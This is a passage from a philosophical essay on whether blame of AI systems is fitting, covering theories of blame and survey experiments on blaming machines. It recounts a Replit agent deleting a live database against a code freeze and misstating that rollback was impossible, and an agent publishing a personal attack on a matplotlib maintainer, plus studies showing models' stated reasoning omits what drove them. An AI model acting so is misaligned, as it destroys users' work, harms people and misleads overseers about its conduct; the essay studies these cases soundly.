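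The line between identifying a cause and condemning a person is hard to draw even when we blame a human. Chislenko, in *Causal Blame*, imagines a forensic expert who blames a car's brakes for a crash. Her supervisor blames the driver, which may mean only that he braked too late. A colleague angrily agrees, and may not know herself which kind of blame she means. Chislenko suggests that interpersonal blame is partly a matter of attention, because we dwell on the people we blame and on their part in what happened. By this measure, a user who orders a new butler and forgets the old one hasn't blamed it, but a user who lies awake going over what it did to the housekeeper might have. Chislenko doesn't offer this as a complete theory, and it can't be one, because an engineer might lie awake over the same fault without blaming the machine.

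The standards that come with a role can also be unfair, so a role can explain why people blame a robot without justifying the blame. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, warn that robots in roles linked to particular social groups may reinforce stereotypes of how those groups behave or ought to behave. If people expect nurses to be women and women to be endlessly patient, they may blame a robot nurse with a woman's voice for being brusque but overlook the same behavior in a robot surgeon.

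### Blame that harms nobody

Altehenger and Menges argue that even if no AI system can be blameworthy, it might still be acceptable to blame one. Philosophers often say that blaming someone who isn't blameworthy is unfair, unjust or undeserved, because blame does its target some harm. If blame can't harm the car, this objection doesn't apply, and the good that blame does may be enough to justify it. Altehenger and Menges don't say that such blame would be fully appropriate, since it would also have to be fitting and deserved. Similarly, they think that adults may sometimes be justified in blaming children because it has good effects, even though the children don't fully deserve it.

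The argument depends on the assumption that blame can't harm the machine. This is plausible for the car, at least if frustrated desires don't count as harm, but Anthropic isn't prepared to assume it about Claude.

Blame can be mistaken even when it harms no one. Suppose a historian accuses a sailor of a murder that somebody else committed. The sailor drowned in 1790 and left no family, so perhaps nothing can harm him now, and the historian's book may have taught thousands of readers to hate cruelty. The historian should still withdraw the accusation, because it is false. The woman on the crossing makes a similar mistake if she thinks the car despised her and it can't despise anyone, but she is right if she thinks only that it put speed ahead of her safety. So whether anything is wrong with her blame depends partly on what she believes about the car.

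Altehenger and Menges discuss a different worry, that blaming the car will distract people from the real culprit, such as its designer or the company. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, thinks that treating AI as a moral agent has this effect, though how often it does is a question for experiments. Altehenger and Menges agree that this danger is sometimes a good reason to blame only the company. But they point out that in some cases there may be no human culprit. In others, the culprit is absent and the victim needs support immediately. They think people may then have sufficient reason to blame the machine, even though their blame has, in a sense, misfired. This is a strange thing to recommend to the bystander at the crossing, who could comfort the woman without saying anything to the car.

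### Quasi-responsibility

Stahl, in *Responsible computers?* (2006), had already looked for a way to get the benefits of holding machines responsible without claiming that they deserve it. He thinks people hold each other responsible to improve society, usually through rewards and punishments. On this view, the traditional conditions of responsibility, such as knowledge, freedom and emotion, matter because sanctions wouldn't work without them. Stahl accepts that computers don't meet these conditions, and says it would be a fallacy to conclude that they are responsible because it would be good if they were.

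Stahl therefore proposes a separate concept, quasi-responsibility. Holding a computer quasi-responsible for an outcome means ascribing the outcome to the computer so that sanctions can follow, without asking whether the computer meets the usual conditions for responsibility. His example is the planning system of a large multinational company, which gathers data, models markets and shapes decisions that may lead to people losing their jobs. Such systems contain centuries of human labour, and what they do can rarely be traced to any individual. People could blame the system itself and refuse to use it, or a court could "sentence it to death" by banning it. Stahl says that humans such as the managers, shareholders and vendor would ultimately feel the effects, and he doesn't want to excuse them. The advantage is that sanctions can be imposed without first finding the guilty programmer.

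A regulator could treat the car in this way and ban the model immediately, but regulators can already do that when a car has faulty brakes. Stahl's concept seems to add a public condemnation of the car, which is useful only if protest and signalling are useful. He also leaves it to the people involved to decide what counts as socially useful. For a self-driving taxi, they would include a company that profits from speed as well as pedestrians.

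Stahl chooses a new word and so avoids having to show that anger at a computer is fitting. Altehenger and Menges can't avoid this as easily, because the blame they want to extend to machines includes anger and resentment.

### Useful blame and fitting blame

The benefits of being angry with the car give us a good reason to want to be angry, but they aren't evidence that the car deserves it. Similarly, a patient who will recover faster if she expects to recover has a good reason to want that belief, but the benefit isn't evidence that she will recover. Stephen Darwall says that good consequences are the wrong kind of reason for practices of holding people responsible, and credits the point to Strawson. Miller (2014), in *"Freedom and Resentment" and Consequentialism*, denies that Strawson made it, though the objection doesn't depend on that.

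Altehenger and Menges can reply that they are justifying the practice of blame, not particular acts of blame. A society might keep the practice because it is useful, while its members blame each other for lying or stealing without thinking about usefulness. This works well for blame between humans, since lying and stealing give people plenty of reasons to blame each other. To extend the practice to the car, we need similar reasons to blame the car, and the usefulness of the practice doesn't supply them.

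Blame may also not work if people engage in it for its benefits. Matthieu Queloz argues that blame can serve its function only if blamers are moved by moral reasons that don't depend on that function. Seeing blame as a mere instrument undermines the authority of those reasons, which Queloz calls an alienation effect. For example, a bystander who shouts at the car to look caring is faking a signal, and others will trust the signal less if they realise this. Gogoshin likewise suggested in 2021 that resentment may influence people best when it is authentic, which may require believing that the wrongdoer ought to have acted differently.

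Altehenger and Menges's argument is a better reason to leave people's spontaneous anger at machines alone than to encourage more of it. Even that reason is fragile, because someone persuaded that the car doesn't merit anger may find it hard to stay angry just because anger has benefits.

A person's relationship to the wrongdoer or the victim can affect which kind of blame is fitting. *Fitting Blame and the Partiality Problem* (2026) points out that this conflicts with the usual definition of blameworthiness, which implies that the same degree of blame is fitting for everyone. The woman on the crossing might therefore be entitled to more anger than someone who reads about her. But her relationship to the car can't make anger fitting if the car is the wrong sort of thing to be angry with.

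In *Robots to Blame?*, Babushkina (2020) argues that blaming a robot doesn't satisfy the rational constraints on blame, or on related responses such as resentment, forgiveness and punishment. She wants to preserve moral practices that we can rationally justify, now that robots are taking on roles that only persons used to fill. Gogoshin takes up her objection that robots lack the necessary psychology, since they can't feel guilty and nobody can forgive them. A passenger who returns to the car after a software update has decided that it is safe, which is different from forgiving it. Gogoshin adds that blaming robots would create a kind of "blame vacuum" and lead to the scapegoating that Danaher feared.

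Babushkina also claims that blaming robots is morally wrong in itself. If that is true, Altehenger and Menges have overlooked a reason not to blame them, because they consider only harm to the machine and the danger that the real culprit will escape. But it is hard to see what the wrong would be if nobody suffers from it. People who get used to blaming things that can't answer might take less trouble to be fair when they blame each other. That would be an effect of blaming robots, though, so it wouldn't show that blaming them is wrong in itself, and we would need evidence that it happens.

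### Criticism without blame

Ten years before his article with Altehenger, Menges questioned whether we need to blame even humans. Wallace argues that blaming wrongdoers expresses a commitment to morality in a way that no other response can. In *How Not to Defend Moral Blame* (2014), Menges replied that some forms of moral sadness also express this commitment, and suggested that Gandhi and Martin Luther King may have fought injustice without blaming their oppressors. He concluded only that it is still an open question whether we should try to give up blame.

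If sadness can do this for human wrongdoing, it should be able to do it for the car's. The bystander could tell the woman how awful it is that a car treats people like that, and then report it. He would be showing solidarity, protesting and helping to get the car fixed, without having to believe that the car merits anger. The principle Altehenger and Menges use doesn't compare blame with such alternatives. If criticism would do nearly as much good with less risk of error, the reason to blame the car is weak.

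Anger may not even be the more effective response. Wang (2025) reports in *What Is Counterproductive about Angry Blame?* that theorists disagree about whether it serves crucial social functions or defeats its own purpose. By 2024 Gogoshin had come to doubt its value, citing evidence that our practices of holding people responsible do harm, and now assumed that AI systems can't be responsible in the traditional sense. In *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, Tollon recommends taking what Strawson called the objective attitude towards AI systems, whether the issue is attributability, answerability or accountability. We already accept that it is unfitting to be angry with a car for breaking down, and Tollon thinks that this remains true of more sophisticated machines.

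Calm criticism has the disadvantage of being easier to fake than anger. But the bystander can be furious with the company that put the car on the road, which will signal his commitment to pedestrians at least as well as anger at the car would. If it later turns out that the company took every reasonable precaution, he will have been unfair to people his anger could hurt, a risk he would have avoided by directing it at the car.

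## AI agents that explain themselves and apologise

Coding agents are language models that run commands and edit files as well as write text. Unlike the self-driving car, which can't answer the woman who shouts at it, some of these agents have explained themselves and apologised when people blamed them. This matters because several philosophers think blame is meant to get a reply.

### What blame asks for

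Michael McKenna, whose account Oimann and Tollon recommend, compares blame to a turn in a conversation. A wrongdoer's action shows how much he cares about other people, so it works like an opening remark. Blame is the reply, and the wrongdoer can then offer an excuse, defend what he did or apologise. Coleen Macnamara argues that even unspoken resentment has the function of getting a wrongdoer to recognise the wrong and make up for it, much as an unsent letter still has an addressee.

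Altehenger and Menges give the example of a friend who tells a mean joke about you. If you tell her it was unacceptable, she can explain herself, learn how the joke looked to you and ask you to forgive her. To do her part properly, she has to grasp your complaint, give her real reasons, acknowledge that she did wrong and behave differently afterwards. Blaming her would still make sense if she refused, because she could have done all this, and the theory requires only that a target be able to reply.

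In 2024 Altehenger and Menges thought we couldn't discuss the rights and wrongs of a decision with AI systems, because the systems couldn't explain it. Even the designers often can't tell why a system reached one conclusion and not another. Altehenger and Menges applied this to language models such as ChatGPT too, and added that it was unclear whether a model could ask for or receive forgiveness.

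### The deleted database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent made by Replit, a company whose customers build software by describing what they want. The project was in a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway. According to Tom's Hardware, the database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

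When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted that it had violated explicit instructions, called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had "panicked instead of thinking". When asked to score its behaviour, it gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of catastrophe. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent also told Lemkin that rolling the database back to an earlier state wouldn't restore the data. He recovered it manually.

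Lemkin wrote on X that he understood Replit was a tool with flaws, but asked how anyone could rely on it if it ignored all orders. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, as SFist (2025) reported, offered Lemkin a refund. The company separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change anything.

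### The attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, free charting software downloaded about 130 million times a month. His *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes what happened in February 2026 after he turned down a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act across the internet with little supervision. Matplotlib requires every code change to involve a human who understands it, and the maintainers had reserved this task for beginners.

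Before Shambaugh blamed the agent, it researched his past work and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice. He had rejected the code because it came from an AI, but the agent also claimed to know his motives, writing that he felt threatened and wanted to "protect his little fiefdom". Willison (2026) noted that the agent responded to the rejection by linking to this post.

Shambaugh replied in the same thread that the post was a wholly inappropriate response and that the agent should have asked for an explanation first. He told it that such personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would be patient. He also wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct. The agent apologised in the thread and in a new blog post, which is preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026). It wrote that it had "crossed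 a line" and had been "personal and unfair".

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, called the project a social experiment, and denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the complaints about the attack, the operator told it only "you should act more professional", and left it running for six more days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's own apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

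Nobody can be sure how independently the agent acted. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without the operator directing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The code change, the attack and the apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity, which suggests that a machine was doing the work. Gizmodo was more sceptical that the agent had acted alone, because a fill-in-the-blanks template had appeared on the blog before the attack, as if someone were instructing the agent how to write. But the operator admits telling the agent to blog, so the template is weak evidence of who chose to attack Shambaugh.

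### Whether the agents took the point

Rathbun apologised for the right thing, the personal attack, and gave sensible reasons for the maintainers' rules, such as the work of reviewing code and the need for trust. However, Shambaugh had just given the agent much the same reasons, and he had also suggested that it ask for clarification next time, which it resolved to do. Repeating what it had just been told doesn't yet show that the agent understood it.

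Semler's signs of moral understanding include reaching the right verdict in similar cases, which is a better test than repetition. Rathbun went on submitting code to other projects, and Shambaugh reports no further attacks. This is mildly encouraging, but the record covers only a few days, and by then the operator had told the agent to behave. The best evidence against the apology is that the agent left the attack online afterwards, even though it ran its own blog and anyone who had realised that a post was unfair would normally take it down.

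Replit's agent had less to work out, because it had broken explicit instructions. It confessed to destroying months of work, but Lemkin got the data back. He told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's claim that it had deleted the database and found out that it was wrong. When people confess to more than they did, we suspect that they are frightened or eager to please, and we don't take the confession as a sign of moral insight.

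Replit, rather than its agent, responded properly to Lemkin's complaint, and the company's engineers made the changes that followed. Separate databases make the same accident less likely whether or not any agent has learned from it.

In a comment that Shambaugh quotes, Rathbun argued that a boss can retrain or dismiss a human subordinate, while an operator can do little to an agent except add a note to its instructions. This is wrong, since an operator can also switch the agent off. Rathbun added that a boss who objects only after the event is less responsible than one who urged restraint beforehand, which is roughly backwards. Shambaugh thought the comment seemed confused. Still, the agent was disputing who should answer for its conduct, and even a bad argument about that is a recognisable move in the conversation McKenna describes.

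It is less clear who was answerable, in Shoemaker's sense, for the attack. The operator could explain why nobody was supervising Rathbun, but wrote that they didn't know why it had decided to attack Shambaugh. Only the agent might have been able to explain that.

Shambaugh doesn't seem to have expected much from the agent's answer. He wrote his reply in the thread mostly for future agents that might read the page, and his blog post for everyone else. He found it "funny, almost endearing" to watch agents get angry, but thought the appropriate response was terror. Fear is compatible with what Strawson called the objective attitude. Altehenger and Menges would say that his blame could still start a valuable conversation among humans, just as people today discuss slaveholders who can no longer explain themselves. That is true, but McKenna's theory requires the agent to take part in the conversation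 rather than just be its topic.

### Whether their explanations are true

Someone who asks for an agent's reasons wants the ones that led it to act, and Champagne doubts that a robot's reports provide them. He points out that iron reliably rusts when it is wet without conceiving of anything as wet. A robot may likewise report what goal it is pursuing without knowing why. The part of the robot that explains an act also may not be the part that produced it, so the robot may just be telling us what we want to hear.

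In a language model, the same network usually issues the commands and writes the explanation, but a version of the problem remains. When Lemkin asked the Replit agent what had happened, the model could presumably reread the session, see that some database queries had come back empty before the deletion, and write what a person might say in that position. "I panicked" fits that record whether or not anything like panic happened inside the model.

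Experiments from 2025 give some support to Champagne's suspicion. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the model estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens.

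Chen, Benton and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints in multiple-choice questions and checked how often models that used a hint mentioned doing so in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The models wrote this reasoning before they answered, so faulty reconstruction afterwards can't explain the omissions.

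People also explain themselves wrongly. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers choosing between identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right. When asked why, the shoppers talked about quality, and none mentioned where the pair was placed. We hold people answerable despite such mistakes, so a machine needn't explain itself perfectly either. But its account must have some connection to what really led it to act.

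A little evidence supports such a connection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model typically apologised and called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier internal activity, the model tended to accept the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for it. So the model seems to have been checking what it had been about to say, not just rereading the text. This ability is unreliable. In a related test, the best model noticed a planted concept only about 20% of the time.

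Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies and hasn't said which model wrote the attack and which wrote the apology. If they were different models, Champagne's warning applies almost literally, because the model that apologised would have had no access to whatever produced the attack and could only have read about it.

Altehenger and Menges doubted whether a model can really explain its decisions. Since they wrote, agents have begun to readily offer explanations, address complaints and dispute their share of the responsibility. The doubt still has force, because a fluent explanation may be false, and the person who asked for it often can't tell.

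### Virtual responsibility

Coeckelbergh would be less troubled by this. In a 2009 article on what he called virtual moral responsibility, he defended relying on appearance and performance. He argued that we already treat each other in much this way, since we can't look into other people's minds either.

By this standard Rathbun did rather well. It protested against what it called discrimination, argued its case and later apologised. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw supported the agent. He says these generally came from people who had followed a link directly to its blog, rather than reading his account or the full discussion. If appearance settles who is responsible, the answer seems to vary with what people have read.

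Coeckelbergh could reply that how things appear to a well-informed observer is what counts. But such an observer would want to know who wrote the attack. If a human was posing as an AI, the posts would look exactly the same, but there would be no artificial agent to hold responsible. Shambaugh argues that the exact scenario doesn't matter, because easy, untraceable defamation is dangerous either way. He is right about the danger, but whom to blame depends heavily on who wrote the posts.

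The comparison with other people's minds is also weaker than it was in 2009, because researchers can now examine a language model's internal workings, though imperfectly. When they examined how one model did a sum, they found that its own explanation of its method was false. With such evidence, we have little excuse for judging the model only by how well it talks.

### An apology from something that may not remember

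An apology usually includes a promise as well as an admission. Rathbun wrote that it would do better at reading projects' policies before contributing. But the file that defined its personality, which OpenClaw calls a "soul" document, included the line "Each session, you wake up fresh." Between sessions, the agent kept only what it had written in its files, and its instructions were to use these files as its memory.

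An apology can have value even if the one who makes it forgets the offence. A man with severe amnesia who insults his neighbour can apologise, promise to be polite to her, and write himself a note to read every morning. He can then keep his promise without remembering the insult. Rathbun could have done the same, since it had permission to edit its soul document. The copy the operator published still contained the instruction "Don't stand down" and nothing about how to treat maintainers. The agent may have recorded the lesson in another file, or the copy may be an old one. But the document also contained the rule "Don't be an asshole", which hadn't prevented the attack, so another note might not have helped much.

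Another difference is that the man with amnesia controls his own notes, while an agent's operator can delete a lesson from its files or start a copy that never had it. Rathbun could therefore keep its promise only as long as its operator let it.

Altehenger and Menges wondered whether a model could be forgiven. Shambaugh offered the agent patience before it apologised, but later asked its operator to shut it down. Nobody would make such a request about a person they had forgiven, so he was probably thinking about safety, not forgiveness.

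The technology news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article containing quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site admitted this, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh thought this was how things should work, because readers knew whom to be unhappy with and the site had to earn back their trust. An agent that can start again under another name has much less to lose, and so does an anonymous operator. The agent's apology was better worded than the operator's, because the agent admitted what it had done wrong and didn't begin with "if".

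## The hiring and hospital experiments, and which view people seem to hold

People who comment on an online quarrel, such as the one between Shambaugh and the agent, are a poor sample of the public. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima and colleagues asked 1,153 US residents whom they blamed when an AI system harmed somebody. Like the experiment on punishing machines, their vignette studies varied a short story between groups. The researchers concluded that the public disagrees about blaming machines in much the same way as philosophers do. Their data are useful but don't support a conclusion this strong.

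### Taylor's job application and Taylor's heart attack

In the first study, 209 participants read about Taylor, a woman who has just graduated and applies for a job at a software firm called Systemy. The firm uses an AI system to decide whom to hire, and the system rejects her. One group read a rejection with no explanation. Another read that the system rejected Taylor because she lacked the necessary experience, and a third read that it rejected her "because you are a woman".

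Participants then rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and its user (Systemy) each deserved for the decision, from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme blame). They also rated how responsible each was for making sure the decision was correct, and explained their answers in a sentence or two.

The second study, with 406 participants, was set in a hospital. Taylor goes to the emergency room after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm, which are common symptoms of a heart attack. An AI system classifies her as a non-critical patient. Depending on the version, it gives no reason, says that she has no pre-existing conditions, or says that she is a woman. After eight hours, either a doctor examines her and prescribes medication, or she has a heart attack and dies.

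An openly sexist explanation is unrealistic, since no sensible firm or hospital would put it in writing. The third study, with 538 participants, therefore added versions in which Taylor is African American and the system gives her race as the reason. It also added versions in which the illness is kidney failure. Doctors may lawfully take race into account in some decisions about kidney disease, so a real system might give race as a reason.

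The table shows the average blame when the system gave no explanation and when it gave a discriminatory one.

| Study | AI system | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (209 people) | 3.25 → 3.18 | 3.51 → 5.25 | 3.91 → 5.07 |
| Hospital (406 people) | 3.62 → 3.71 | 4.27 → 4.96 | 4.74 → 5.06 |
| Hospital, more versions (538 people) | 3.05 → 3.17 | 3.88 → 4.88 | 4.65 → 4.93 |

Participants blamed the developer much more when the system was discriminatory than when it gave no reason, and in the hiring study they blamed the firm much more too. But they blamed the system itself about as much in both cases.

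A harmless explanation, such as Taylor's lack of experience, made no reliable difference to how much participants blamed anyone. Some advocates of explainable AI had hoped that explanations would direct the public's attention to the humans responsible. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues, 2024), participants sorted photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous with the help of an AI app, then imagined that the app's mistake had poisoned a friend. In the first experiment, people whose app had highlighted the features behind its decisions blamed it slightly less (3.72 against 4.15, on a scale from 1 to 7). In a second experiment with 501 people, none of three kinds of explanation made a significant difference.

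### Bad reasons and bad outcomes

Most of us would blame a human manager more for turning Taylor down because she was a woman than for misjudging her experience. The first reason shows contempt for her, and on Strawson's account, resentment is a response to such contempt. Participants didn't react to the system's reason this way. They seem to have looked for ill will in the people who built or used the system.

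Lima and colleagues suggest, following earlier work by Yochanan Bigman and others, that people think machines lack the mental capacities that prejudice requires. That would fit the property view. However, average blame could also stay flat if some participants blamed the system more for its sexism and others blamed it less because the sexism reminded them of its developers.

In two of the studies in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), by contrast, people blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that followed one, and the difference was the same for humans and machines. The two results may be compatible. Taylor's system does the same thing to her in every version of the story and only its stated reason changes, so participants could easily have attributed that reason to somebody else.

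Taylor's death, unlike the system's reason, affected how much people blamed the machine. Average blame of the system rose from 3.15 to 3.75 in the second study and from 2.74 to 3.54 in the third. Lima and colleagues describe harm as having little or no effect on blame of machines, which understates their results. In the third study, the rise for the system (0.80) was almost as large as the rise for the hospital (0.82), and larger than the rise for the developer (0.45).

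So participants blamed the system more when things turned out worse, but not when it had a worse reason. We treat mere causes the same way, blaming a storm more for sinking a ferry than for delaying it without asking about its motives. Some of the ratings may therefore express causal blame, which is compatible with thinking that nobody could sensibly resent a machine. But participants also blamed the hospital more when Taylor died, and the survey asked how much blame the system "deserved", which would be odd to ask about a storm.

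### The reasons people gave

In the first study, participants who mentioned the developer or the user when explaining their rating of the system blamed the system less than those who didn't (2.56 against 3.41). Lima and colleagues suspected that these people excused the machine because it could only do what its programmers had made it do. If so, people should blame a machine more when it is more autonomous.

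They tried to test this in the third study by telling some participants that the system had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developers. The attempt failed because participants hardly came to see the system as more autonomous. The extra information accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how far people thought the developer controlled the decision. It also had no significant effect on blame, but given how little it changed people's view of the system, this doesn't show that autonomy is irrelevant to blame. The story also said that the system had learned from past decisions about patients, so a reader might reasonably have thought that it was copying the staff.

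Two members of Lima's team then sorted the written explanations into four categories, and an explanation could belong to more than one. The team left out 160 participants, including those whose answers made no sense and those who thought the decision was correct or blamed no agent in particular. For the remaining 993, they used a regression, a statistical model that estimates how many points of blame go with each kind of reason when the other reasons and the details of the story stay the same.

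| Reason | Example | People | Blame of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine is at fault | "the AI made the judgment" | 417 | +1.77 |
| Machines can't be blamed | "blame cannot be assigned to software" | 174 | −1.36 |
| Its programming | "AI was developed by humans" | 443 | −1.02 |
| How people used it | "humans should still be reviewing the decisions" | 194 | +0.10 |

The last figure is too small to distinguish from zero. The model's baseline is 3.135, the blame it predicts someone in the hiring study would assign if they read no explanation from the system and gave none of these reasons.

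Suppose that Ana and Ben both read this version of the story. Ana writes that the AI made the judgment, so the model predicts that she gives the AI 3.135 + 1.765 = 4.90 points of blame on a scale from 0 to 6. Ben writes that you can't blame software, which only does what people program it to do, so his predicted rating is 3.135 − 1.364 − 1.019 = 0.75, more than four points lower. Their predicted ratings for the developer are almost the same, at 4.10 for Ana and 4.00 for Ben.

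A third participant might write that the system was at fault but was acting as its programmers intended. The model predicts 3.135 + 1.765 − 1.019 = 3.88 for this person, so mentioning the programming reduces the blame without removing it.

The full model accounts for about 44% of the variation in blame of the system (an adjusted R² of 0.438), but only about 3% (0.032) without the four categories of reasons. So what someone wrote about the machine predicts how much they blamed it far better than what happened to Taylor does. The same reasons are much weaker predictors of how people rated the humans. The models for the developer and the user account for about 11% and 8% of the variation.

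Lima and colleagues conclude that how much people blame a machine depends mainly on whether they think machines can be blamed, and that harm no longer matters once we account for this belief. The second claim is doubtful because their non-significant estimate, a rise of 0.30 points when Taylor died, applies only to stories in which the system gave no explanation. Adding the model's other terms gives a rise of 0.51 points when the explanation was harmless and 0.57 when it was discriminatory.

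### How much the reasons explain

The difference between 3% and 44% is less impressive than it looks, because participants gave their reasons alongside their ratings. If we asked people to score a film out of ten and say why, then sorted their comments by whether they liked it, the comments would predict the scores very well, but we wouldn't learn much about what makes people like films.

The first category includes answers that the system was to blame, and the second includes answers that it couldn't be held responsible. Someone who has just given the machine a zero and then writes that nobody can blame a machine has mostly repeated her rating. The strong relationship between the ratings and the written answers shows that people are consistent, but it doesn't show that a prior belief about machines produced their ratings.

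Answers about programming are more informative, because saying that the system acted on its programming doesn't imply how much to blame it. Participants who gave this answer blamed the system about a point less. But they may have decided on the rating first and thought of the programming afterwards, much as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment cited quality to explain their choice among identical stockings.

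A better experiment would ask people whether a machine can deserve blame, then show them a story about a machine a week later. Or it could give some participants an argument that machines can't be blamed, and see whether they then blamed the machine less. If they did, that would be much stronger evidence that people's general views about machines affect whom they blame.

### Whether the public divides like the philosophers

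Lima and colleagues liken the participants who refused to blame the system to defenders of the property view. They liken those who did blame it to defenders of the social view, on the grounds that these participants saw the machine as part of a social structure such as a hospital.

The comparison works best for people like Ben. But the participant who said "blame cannot be assigned to software" didn't name a capacity that software lacks. Véliz would say that it can't feel, and Johnson that it has no mental states of its own. The participant may have had something like this in mind, or may have thought that blaming software is pointless because it won't apologise or lose its job. Someone on either side of the dispute could hold that second view, because it is about whether blame does any good.

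Answers about programming come closest to identifying a capacity the machine lacks, since they suggest it had no control over what it did. They are a rough version of Hakli and Mäkelä's argument about robots and brainwashing.

The comparison is weaker for people like Ana. "The AI made the judgment" is a claim about the machine, that it decided something. Altehenger and colleagues, who think blame depends on what is going on inside the target, could say much the same about Tesber, the ruthless taxi. Ana may require less of a target than Ben does. To express the social view, she would have to write something like "it was doing a triage nurse's job, so we should judge it like a nurse". None of the answers Lima and colleagues quote resembles this.

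The ratings of responsibility for getting the decision right are a little closer to the idea of a role, because a role carries duties. Participants gave the system an average of 2.66 in the hiring study and about 3.3 in both hospital studies. They gave developers between 4.1 and 4.4, and users between 4.0 and 4.9. So they assigned the machine some duty, but less than they assigned the humans. If people blame a machine because it fills a role, participants who assigned it more duty should also have blamed it more when it failed.

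Survey participants also said how intentional the system's decision was and whether the system could have decided differently. Under the property view, blame depends on properties like these. Comparing these answers with the blame ratings would have tested the two views more directly than sorting explanations did, but Lima and colleagues didn't report such a comparison.

The many participants who mentioned programming are also hard to assign to either view. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that the public has more than two positions, since some people see an AI system as a subordinate of its developers and users and blame it moderately. A participant in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* said of one AI, "It's looking out for its best interests", and immediately added that this must come from whoever had programmed it. This person apparently believed that the AI had interests of its own, but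 still called its behaviour "a problem with the programmer".

### What people mean by blame

Lima and colleagues deliberately didn't define blame for their participants. They wanted to know how people use the word, and thought that if they defined it, they would only measure how well people could follow the definition. This makes the answers more natural but harder to compare with a philosophical dispute. Ana and Ben might give ratings four points apart without disagreeing about anything, if Ana means that the system caused Taylor's rejection and Ben means that it makes no sense to resent a computer program.

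Lima and colleagues accept part of this. They point out that someone might blame an AI system to signal a commitment to certain norms and blame its developer to condemn immoral behaviour, and that you couldn't tell the difference from the ratings.

Their earlier paper, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), gives some reason to worry. It asked about eight notions of responsibility in stories about bail decisions, and the answers fell into two clusters, so people's answers depend on which notion a survey asks about. Participants gave AI and human advisers similar levels of causal responsibility, blame and liability, but gave the AI less responsibility for what ought to happen in future, as participants did in the stories about Taylor.

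Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave their participants much more guidance. They trained 199 Americans to act as mock jurors and apply simplified legal tests, such as whether someone exercising reasonable care would have acted differently. The jurors then divided the fault for accidents involving AI among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. Only 36% gave the AI any fault in at least one of their two cases. The training alone may not explain the difference from Taylor's stories, because these jurors' shares of fault had to total 100%, while Lima's participants could blame everyone as much as they liked.

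The jurors who did blame the AI disagreed about why. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting a company's files "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35% for the same accident but added that the AI could delete the files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. Both jurors discussed what the AI did and how free it was to do it, and neither mentioned a role.

### Machines with minds

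If people blame machines for the reasons the property view gives, those who see more of a mind in a machine should blame it more. Psychologists call seeing a mind in something "mind perception", and usually distinguish agency, such as the ability to plan, from experience, such as the ability to feel.

In the first of three studies in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as software that labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. They divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. The AI received only about 8% on average, but, as expected, people who thought it had more agency or experience gave it more (correlations of 0.36 and 0.39).

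Joo then varied how the AI was described. Some participants read about an AI called Tay, "a tall 30-year-old male" who likes coffee and has a dog, while others read about an unnamed program that did the same thing. Those who read about Tay saw more of a mind in the AI and thought it was more at fault (3.03 against 2.36, on a scale from 1 to 7). In a final study, participants assigned 10% of the responsibility to an AI named Tony who plays the guitar and 6% to a nameless one, though the statistical evidence for this difference is weak.

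These experiments show that describing a machine as if it were a person can increase blame, but they don't show that people blamed the machine because they thought it had a mind. A name, a dog and a favourite film also make an AI seem like a member of the community. Coeckelbergh would predict the same result, since he thinks people extend their reactive attitudes to machines that look and act like people. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to describe one AI as able to plan and feel but with no name or hobbies, and another as a charming character that is unable to plan or feel.

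Mara and colleagues found almost no connection between how much people blamed a machine and whether they thought it had a mind. In their second experiment, participants blamed the mushroom app almost as much as they blamed themselves (4.63 and 4.74 out of 7), yet they mostly denied that it had a mind of its own (1.99 out of 5) or free will (1.80). Participants who attributed more mind or free will to the app blamed it no more than others did (correlations of 0.01 and 0.02).

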